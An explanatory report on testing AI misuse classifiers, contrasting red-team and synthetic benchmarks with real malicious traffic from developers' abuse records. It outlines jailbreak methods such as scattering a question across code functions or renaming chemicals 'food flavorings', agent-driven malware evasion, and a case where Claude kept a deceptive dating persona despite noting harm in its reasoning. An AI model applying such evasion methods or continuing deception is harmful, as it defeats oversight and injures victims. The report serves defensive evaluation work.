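# Red-team misuse queries and real malicious traffic in the evaluation of misuse classifiers

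## What does a misuse classifier do, and how is it tested?

A misuse classifier scores the use of an AI model for signs of harm, so that the model's developer can block that use or send it to a reviewer. Companies that offer large language models to the public run such classifiers because a capable model can help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. They also train the models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or packaging a request that get past the refusal. A separate classifier can stop a request that the model would have answered.

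Developers test a misuse classifier on harmful requests. Most of these come from red-teamers, people whom the developer has asked or paid to act as attackers, or from other language models. The classifier is meant to stop real users who have their own aims. Developers find these users through abuse investigations and describe them in threat-intelligence reports, which are published accounts of malicious operations on their services. A high detection rate against red-teamers does not establish how well the classifier detects real attackers.

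### What the classifier reads

The narrowest classifiers take a single message as input. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) classified user prompts and model responses separately, reasoning that users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it.

Classifiers that check the prompt and the response separately can miss attacks that are recognizable only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble them, so the input classifier received only harmless-looking code. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that had no access to the question. The team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude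 models, replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the response alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate per attempt fell by about half, though two vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable comparison.

Some misuse is detectable only over a longer period of activity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes automated systems that also look for unsafe patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits into a larger attack. An account that passes a set risk threshold can go to deeper review. A test's unit of analysis is whatever it counts as one case (a message, a conversation, an account, or a whole operation), and a detection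 rate for one unit does not convert into a rate for another.

### How developers build classifiers

A trained text classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Llama Guard is an early one. Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of them to train a seven-billion-parameter model and kept the rest for testing. The model receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to that first word is the score.

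A prompted language model can classify misuse without additional training. The developer writes an instruction that describes the misuse, attaches the user's text and parses the model's reply for a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several of Google's Gemini models in this role in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. But using a second model of comparable ability to check every request can double the cost of the service.

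Probes avoid most of that cost. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, multiplies the activations *x* at each token by the weights, averages over the *n* tokens and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

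score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ + *b* )

A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A cascade puts a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs much more. In the version Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe clears everything below a lower threshold, flags everything above an upper one, and passes only the uncertain middle to a language model. Anthropic's production design runs a probe on all exchanges, sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned Claude model, and then gives the two scores almost equal weight. OpenAI's first tier only decides whether a message touches on biology or cybersecurity. Its second tier, a model that reasons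 about the content, then places a response in a taxonomy of threats. When the second stage receives only what the first stage sends it, as in OpenAI's design, it cannot catch a case that the first stage let through. If the first stage passes on 95% of malicious cases and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90% overall.

### What follows a flag

The most direct consequence of a classifier's flag is a block. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added probes (which it calls activation classifiers) that can pause an answer midway while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or stops for good. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model.

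Flags also accumulate against accounts. OpenAI may respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for a vetted-access programme, or a suspension or ban, sometimes after a person reviews the record. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher-risk. The policy covers most dual-use cybersecurity requests, which could come from either an attacker or a legitimate professional. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool, since defenders testing their own systems can trigger the same flags.

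### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Four quantities describe the result.

- Recall is the share of malicious cases that the classifier flags. One minus recall is the miss rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct.
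- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is malicious.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Anthropic describes the choice as the size of a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that the company blocks to be more confident of stopping the dangerous ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and also chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. Their chosen probe design then missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of short ordinary ones. With a weight of 1 on misses, as in an earlier version of the work, it missed 16.7% and flagged 0.21%.

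Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*:

precision = *rπ* / ( *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*) )

If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 conversations are malicious, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations, whatever its recall.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|
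| True flags | 90 | 50 |
| False flags | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | about 1,090 | about 1,050 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Missed malicious conversations | 10 | 50 |

The classifier now catches half of malicious attempts instead of nine in ten, but the total number of flags has fallen by less than 4%. The number of false flags would vary by about 30 between such batches by chance alone. An operator who reviews every flag will notice that true flags have dropped from 90 to 50, but the same drop would occur if recall had stayed at 90% and only 56 people had tried anything malicious. The operator could use the last row of the table to tell these explanations apart, but never sees that row.

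Other fields that look for rare abuse face the same limit. In *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with abuse of a security product rather than an AI model, recall means the share of known past incidents that the detector would have caught. Incidents that nobody discovered are left out of the calculation. The developers also fixed a conservative flag rate in advance, because investigators can work through only so many leads before they tire. Such a cap limits how far any operator can raise recall by accepting more false alarms.

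### Test distribution and real distribution

An operator cannot calculate recall from its own flags, so it has to run the classifier on cases it already knows are malicious. These cases come from three sources: red-team queries, which are harmful requests by people playing the attacker; synthetic queries, which come from a language model or a template; and observed malicious traffic, which is activity by real users that a developer has found and judged to be malicious. This report calls red-team and synthetic queries "written attacks", and how they are made affects what they contain.

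The attacks in the test follow a distribution *Q*, and the malicious cases in real use follow a distribution *P*. The test measures recall on *Q*, but the operator wants to know recall on *P*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes this problem for tests of the language models themselves. If a model produces no harmful output on a sample from *Q*, that result puts an upper limit on its rate of harm under *Q*, but not under *P* unless a further assumption links the two distributions. This is because all the failures could lie in one region of possible requests that is arbitrarily rare in *Q* and arbitrarily common in *P*.

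The same argument applies to classifiers. Suppose a classifier misses every attack in a language that its makers neglected and catches all others. If those attacks make up 1% of the attacks in the test set and 60% of real attacks, recall is 99% in the test and 40% in use. A larger test set with the same mix of attacks would not correct this. By Kaur's arithmetic, a classifier that caught all of 520 independently drawn attacks would have a miss rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but only on attacks drawn in the same way as those 520.

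A defensible link between the mix of attacks in real use, *P*, and the mix in the test, *Q*, would help in inferring the real miss rate from the measured one. One option is a bound on how much the two mixes differ. If no kind of attack is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test, the real miss rate is at most *c* times the measured one. For example, if *c* is 3 and the measured miss rate is 10%, the real miss rate is at most 30%. Another option is to assume that the classifier catches each kind of attack equally often in the test and in real use. An analyst who knew the real mix could then reweight the test results to match it. Both approaches require knowledge of *P*, and both fail for a kind of attack that no tester thought of, because the test doesn't include it.

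A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a classifier and the data it receives in use. Kaur measured one part of this shift by comparing two standard collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from a public dataset of real chatbot conversations. The harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries are a sample of ordinary use, which a good attack set should not resemble, so the harmful prompts could still be close to what real attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this.

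### Two error rates, two kinds of data

The problem of *P* and *Q* affects the two error rates unequally, because developers commonly measure false positives on real traffic and misses on written attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in shadow mode for a month, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores, and the system flagged 0.05% of that traffic. To measure misses, they relied on red-teamers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. The Gemini probe study also included real user traffic in its benign tests, but its attacks were all expert-written or machine-generated.

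False positives are easier to measure than misses. Nearly all traffic is benign, so the share a classifier flags is close to its false positive rate, and nobody has to read conversations to estimate it. In the worked example, at 90% recall, the classifier flags 0.109% of traffic and its false positive rate is 0.1%. Finding misses requires reading unflagged conversations. A reviewer sampling them at random would need to read about 20,000 to expect one miss at 50% recall, or about 100,000 at 90%, and would then have to recognise a dual-use request as malicious. Confirmed malicious cases are therefore scarce, and testers supplement them with attacks written by red teams.

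The two published numbers therefore describe different populations. The false positive rate comes from a month of traffic on a real service, while the recall comes from whatever queries the red-teamers tried. Precision calculated from both holds for a real service only if recall is the same for real attackers.

Some developers include real cases in the recall test. OpenAI's set for GPT-5.6 combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic, conversations its investigators supplied, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in production. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI chose hard cases, which may lower these figures. It reports recall separately for prompts and responses but not by source, so the monitor's recall on the conversations investigators supplied could be well above or below either figure.

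## How are red-team and synthetic misuse queries made?

Researchers make red-team and synthetic misuse queries by writing lists of harmful requests, filling in a table of harm categories, having language models generate and reword requests, asking specialists to write questions in their own field, or paying people to break a working system. Each method creates patterns in the data that would be there regardless of what real attackers did.

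### Lists of explicit requests

Much of the public test material derives from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The team wrote 50 instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed an uncensored language model five of them, chosen at random, and asked it for ten more until the list reached 520. Each entry is a complete command in a single message and usually names the harm outright.

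A model that imitates a few examples tends to repeat them. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how similar the AdvBench entries are to one another. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the entries had a near-duplicate. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. The 520 entries therefore provide far fewer than 520 independent tests.

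The wording is repetitive too. The most frequent phrases in AdvBench and its successor HarmBench include "commit identity theft", "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught", so a classifier could do well on these benchmarks by learning their vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter call these phrases triggering cues, and they found that language models complied far more often once the cues were removed. They also argue that even minimally capable attackers rarely write like this, but word counts from the two benchmarks cannot establish that, because the benchmarks contain no attackers' messages.

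To build *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies. Several of the researchers then wrote 510 requests, in seven categories, for things that would break laws or widely held norms. A hundred of the requests come with a supporting text, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to mislead. Using a search engine, one author could fulfil 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests, but none of 20 sampled requests with supporting texts.

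Mazeika and colleagues also removed or altered requests that many people might make for honest reasons. They give the example of encryption code, which a developer might want for security software and a criminal for ransomware. This filtering makes sense in a test of refusals, since a model should usually write that code. But it leaves a test of misuse classifiers without dual-use requests, which are the hardest to judge.

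The lists also reuse one another's requests. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful requests, 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. It adds 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which expose a defence that only reacts to keywords. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main descendants. Because these benchmarks share requests, good results on several of them are not fully independent evidence.

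### Filling a taxonomy and multiplying it

Researchers who write whatever queries come to mind cover some harms more than others. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, sorted the requests from ten earlier data sets into 44 categories and found nearly three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. To balance the categories, they included ten requests in each, 440 in total, and wrote new ones where the earlier data sets had too few.

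The quota keeps a few popular topics from dominating the average, but it carries no information about how often attackers ask for each thing.

Xie and colleagues then rewrote every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to logic, other languages and encodings, which added 8,800 requests. The wording changes while the intent stays fixed, so such a set is good for measuring how much wording matters. But it still contains only 440 intents. A classifier that cannot recognize some kind of fraud can miss all 21 versions of one request about it, and all those misses reflect the same gap.

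Using models to write the queries has become common because it is cheap. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open data sets on language model safety, found a trend towards fully synthetic sets and a clear lack of naturalistic ones.

In technical fields, someone has to check that requests that sound hazardous really are. The 3,000 requests in *SoSBench* (2025), 500 in each of six scientific domains, were generated by a pipeline and then inspected manually. Other teams have experts write the requests, as Kramár and colleagues did for part of their Gemini tests. Experts are likely to use the right terms and ask for the step that matters, so a set they write can leave out the confused and badly aimed requests that novices seeking the same result might send.

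### BELLS

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) combined several of these methods in a benchmark called BELLS. They gathered 990 prompts, mostly from existing public data sets, and divided them equally into benign, borderline and harmful. The 330 harmful prompts cover 11 categories, with 30 prompts in each. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and two human reviewers had to agree on the label for every borderline and harmful prompt.

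The team then expanded the 330 harmful prompts into 4,165 disguised versions, about 13 for each original. Of these, 3,557 wrap the request in a story or role-play template, 548 alter the text itself (for example, by encoding it), and 60 come from a language model that revises an attack until it works. Mariaccia and colleagues reweighted the three families to keep the templates from dominating, so each of the 60 model-revised prompts counts about nine times as much as a templated one.

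The tests date from early 2025 and used models that are now old. A general model given only a short instruction to sort prompts into harmful and benign did better than the specialised products. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether disguised or plain, and flagged 1.5% of benign ones. LLM Guard, an open-source product, caught 80% of the disguised prompts and 0.2% of the plain ones. (The paper's summary table swaps the headings of the disguised and plain columns, as its breakdown by category shows.) LLM Guard apparently responded to signs of a jailbreak and very little to whether the request was harmful.

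GPT-4 caught 87% of the plain requests, which were split equally among 11 categories, so a different mix of misuse would give a different figure. It caught every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those in the category "expert advice".

BELLS ranks systems by a single score:

score = ¼ (recall on disguised prompts) + ¼ (recall on plain prompts) + ½ (1 − false positive rate)

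In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that this measures the wrong thing. The critic argued that ordinary users do not write jailbreaks, so blocking every prompt that looks like one does little harm. In the critic's view, the important measure is recall on very harmful requests that the model would actually answer, at a very low false positive rate on real traffic. The critic also thought that detecting known jailbreak patterns was a reasonable defence against unsophisticated attackers if the model refuses plain requests.

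The authors replied that people do write convoluted prompts for honest reasons, such as fiction. A good classifier should tell a nested story that asks for a pancake recipe from one that asks for a bomb. They accepted the point about unsophisticated attackers, but said existing products were also unreliable on plain harmful requests. Another of their results supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half, so an operator could not rely on the model's own refusals to stop plain harmful requests.

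The critic has the better case on the choice of metric. In the earlier example of a million conversations with 100 malicious ones, GPT-4's rates would produce about 15,000 false flags alongside 87 true ones, yet the false flags would lower the BELLS score by less than 0.01. The benchmark also has too few benign prompts, only 330, to measure recall at a very low false positive rate. A system that flags none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of about 0.9%. These prompts are also plainly innocent questions about films or snake bites, so even a classifier that is too strict with chemists or security researchers would easily recognize them as benign.

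### From written rules to production traffic

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic as well as on attacks, which brings them closer to the critic's standard. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The chemical weapons version prohibits help with acquiring, producing and weaponising listed agents, and it also lists related topics that are permitted, such as school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.

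The rules served as a recipe for data:

1. A language model trained to be helpful, without training to refuse, wrote queries for each category and then wrote answers to them.
2. A second, prompted model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translation, paraphrase and known styles of jailbreak.
4. They added a pool of harmless text from outside contractors.

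None of this data came from production conversations. Including the permitted topics improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed false positive rate, probably because the classifier learned to distinguish them from prohibited ones and could therefore use a lower threshold.

For one version, the team also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. They left these out of a later version because the supposedly benign examples came too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier.

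The test attacks were synthetic as well. Sharma and colleagues took ten questions about chemical weapons and applied combinations of jailbreak techniques to them. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards, a check missing from many benchmarks. They also held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these by itself and 95% with the classifiers.

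Those attempts used new techniques, but they were all based on ten questions, with about 570 attempts for each, and their subjects were covered by the same written rules used to generate the training data. The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximise detection on its jailbreak data set, so the 95% may be slightly too high. The result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise chemical-weapons questions when they are disguised in unfamiliar ways. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a request for something that the people who wrote the rules did not think of.

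On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The effect was larger for people whose work is close to prohibited topics. On chemistry questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to those the model refused. On a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, they flagged 26%.

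### Paid red-teamers

Before building that version, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on a prototype through the company HackerOne. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. About 800 people applied, 405 received invitations and an estimated 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten. It paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

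None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which no company could accept in a product. The bounty programme's thousands of hours of human attacks tested only this prototype. The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a different set of classifiers, which users could have tolerated but which nobody in the programme attacked.

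The participants' logs differ usefully from synthetic data because some people approached a harmful question gradually over many messages, split it into innocent-looking parts or used other language models to help. An automatic grader decided whether participants got paid by comparing each answer with a list of expected facts, and this shaped what they wrote. In the most successful reports, participants had mostly either reworded the question until it looked harmless or got the model to write at such length that some of the expected facts turned up. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the weakest part of the system was the grading rather than the classifiers.

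In a follow-up test, the team gave a random tenth of the red-team prompts to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% drew an answer that passed the grader. The researchers think this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the defences. Most of the sampled prompts would therefore have been of little use to someone who wanted a weapon, even without a classifier. With both classifiers running, the share that passed fell to 0.5%.

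For Constitutional Classifiers++, the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues again trained on synthetic data and paid red-teamers to pursue a fixed set of questions, this time eight. They count a serious vulnerability only when a single attack gets detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight. An attack that gets four harmful answers past the classifier is not counted, so the one vulnerability that red-teamers found in the production system cannot be converted into a miss rate.

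The outcome also depended on who was attacking. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate version of the system and found five serious vulnerabilities, but no single attack that got it to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The two papers' refusal rates on production traffic, 0.38% and 0.05%, are not directly comparable. The first is an increase measured on a sample of conversations, and the second is a share of all queries over a month. Cunningham and colleagues also report that their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073%. By that comparison, the new architecture accounts for a modest part of the apparent drop. The researchers list training data that better represents production traffic as a possible improvement.

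In both programmes Anthropic chose the questions and based the reward on the answers, which favours finding a reusable trick over working through a sustained project. Sharma and colleagues note that a non-expert working through a real process could probably recover from some mistakes by asking further questions. Bounty participants had no reason to ask them, because nobody was going to carry out the instructions. The participants were also unusually skilled and persistent, and they knew how the system was built. Their attempts may be harder to catch than those of most real attackers, but cover much less of what a real attacker would need to ask.

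## What does malicious use look like in developers' records?

Unlike bounty participants, who pursue set questions, the people in developers' abuse records want victims' money, an audience or access to a network, and they use an AI model as one tool among several. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of what their investigators find, either as statistics on banned accounts or as descriptions of individual operations. Much of the activity is ordinary office work and programming, but openly malicious requests are also common, and the mix varies by type of harm.

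### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. The sample is not random, because it includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to analyse.

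The team summarised what each account's user had done, extracted the attack behaviours from the summary, and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security analysts use as a shared vocabulary. ATT&CK lists techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data. The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

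| Behaviour | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted code they could prepare before an attack, and far fewer used Claude inside a network they had already entered. Lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others) appears in only 54 accounts. Together with gaining higher privileges, removing stolen data and causing damage, it makes up 8.7% of all observations.

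ATT&CK labels classify an activity by what it does, regardless of how the user asked for it. A program that collects files from a computer could get the same label whether the user called it spyware or a backup tool. The figures therefore show that malware development was common among these accounts, but not how many users described it openly.

These users rarely relied on chat alone. In 80% of the accounts, the user misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having the model write and run programs. By contrast, most of the written attacks in public benchmarks are requests for a text answer only.

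### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact.

Conventional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. The team chose addition so that partial cases would still receive points. One of its examples is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working, self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Another is a user who deliberately builds malware but has no known victim. Multiplication would score both at zero. The drawback of addition is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

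A test set that labels every case as malicious or benign has no good label for the accidental exploit. The user had no malicious intent, but Anthropic would still want to know about the conversation.

The average score was 46.8, while accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring, so using it raises an account's score.

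Several things that analysts usually look at were poor guides to the score:

- The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27, so technique count accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.
- Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, after the team removed skill from the total to avoid comparing it with itself.
- Users of the chat interface, the coding tools and the programming interface (API) had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

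The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The team attributes this to users asking for more help inside victims' networks, but accepts that better detection may have contributed. The score also depends partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to those classifiers could have changed it even if users' behavior had not.

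### Why the highest-scoring actor looked ordinary

One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored 100. Anthropic had disclosed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

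Part of the explanation is probably how the study counts techniques. The 13,873 observations come to about 17 per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so the study seems to have counted each technique once per account, however often the user employed it. If so, someone who tries a technique on one machine gets the same entry as someone who automates it against thousands.

A broad range of techniques has also become easier to acquire. Guru and colleagues note that a repertoire of 16 techniques, now the median among banned accounts, might have pointed to a mature and well-funded operation five years ago.

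The group differed from the others mainly in how much of the attack it left to the model. It connected Claude Code to open-source tools for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. It then built software that let the model run commands, assess the results and move from one stage of the attack to the next with little human involvement. ATT&CK has entries for the individual steps but none for letting a model choose among them. The risk score does reflect this, because it includes the model's contribution.

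Guru and colleagues expect this kind of orchestration to become the main difference between dangerous actors and the rest. The score ranks such actors highly by design, so it is not independent evidence for that, and the study describes only one of them in detail. But the case shows that a list of techniques can leave out the most dangerous feature of an operation. A misuse classifier that looks for forbidden techniques one message at a time can miss that feature too.

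### Four operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of models. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse. Four of the cases differ sharply in what the users asked for and how long the operations took.

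In one espionage operation, a Russian group whose activity matches public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, from researching targets and sending deceptive emails to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents modified the program until the product no longer detected it. The human operators intervened mainly to edit the saved instructions for these workflows. Much of the text in such an operation probably comes from scripts, tools and the model, whereas people usually type red-team queries by hand.

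**Extortion.** Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into companies and took their API keys, which are codes that let a program use an AI service at the key owner's expense. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and continue work on an online shop for stolen payment cards. They often gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and left the details to it. Individual break-ins were fast, and one went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

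The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so the malicious requests arrived under that customer's name. In a separate, month-long political hacking campaign run entirely on stolen keys, the attacker deliberately mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. In such cases, a single account's record contains requests from both an innocent user and an attacker.

A Chinese app studio ran a dating scam through more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or at most about 94 per person. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible within a conversation. Claude stayed in character in virtually every sampled exchange, including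 a few in which it identified the harm in its reasoning.

These messages were harmful because the victims thought they were talking to people and the studio charged them for it, but neither fact was in the text. An honest companionship app could produce nearly identical messages, so even a perfect classifier that read only single conversations could not flag the studio's messages and pass the app's.

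A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher asked for help with scientific literature, study design, data analysis and editing. They concealed their location, and they used only older, weaker models because Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. In another case, the customer of an access reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the proposal centred on weakening a virus.

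Anthropic does not assert that these scientists meant to cause harm. It judged the cases by the subject of the research, the institutions behind it and the efforts to hide where the users were. The classifier left two further cases, on toxins, largely unblocked by design, because it is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. These cases count as misses if the test's designers decide that the work was malicious, a question the investigators leave open.

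When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier that treated a link to such an institution as proof of misuse would flag a lot of harmless work.

### Office work at OpenAI

OpenAI's reports are mostly about scams and influence operations, and they describe more clerical work than Anthropic's cyber cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and manipulative messages. They also used it to update their website, analyse their accounts, track departments' performance and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One daily report listed the amount the scammers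 hoped to extract from each victim at the end, which they called the "kill" value.

A second group, posing as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, used the model most often to translate messages to and from its targets. It also asked for fake lawyers' registration records and membership cards. The translation requests looked routine, but the text to be translated was part of the fraud, so a classifier would need to examine that text as well as the task to have a chance of detecting these requests.

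A third case showed fewer signs of misuse. Users whose accounts probably originated in China drafted emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit intelligence sources, partly because the users concealed their identities with a fake company. It acknowledged that some of the requests resembled plausible recruitment emails, and it could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

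Influence operations involve routine office work as well as persuasion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, likely working for a Chinese technology company, that asked ChatGPT for short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, which accounts posing as Americans would post. The group also had ChatGPT polish its work reports, extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks and format data for spreadsheets. ChatGPT refused the group's request for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident.

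OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a sham research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, an Italian news article that quotes OpenAI's findings, reports that the Russian operation used AI mainly to draft internal reports. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators also asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. Some requests were overtly deceptive. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

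These internal reports are valuable to investigators because they describe operations that the developer could not otherwise observe. They are also unreliable, since they include any false claims of credit that people make to their managers. OpenAI also could not verify the scammers' figures for victims and income.

In cyber misuse, by contrast, attackers are increasingly going beyond basic prompting to use autonomous frameworks with several AI agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026). In Anthropic's September cases, attackers ranging from state services to lone individuals also used such frameworks. As this spreads, single typed requests will make up a shrinking share of malicious cyber traffic.

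### Is real abuse mundane?

Many of the tasks in real abuse are mundane, such as translation, spreadsheets and progress reports, but many users in the records worded their requests bluntly, as the benchmarks do. Golchin and Wetter had expected real attackers to avoid such wording.

A man in Bangladesh ran a program named "fake_news_3.py" that requested fabricated political stories in fixed batches, and he described the output as fake news. A worker in the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists disguised their location to access Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. These users apparently saw less need to hide what they were doing from the software than from their audiences or victims.

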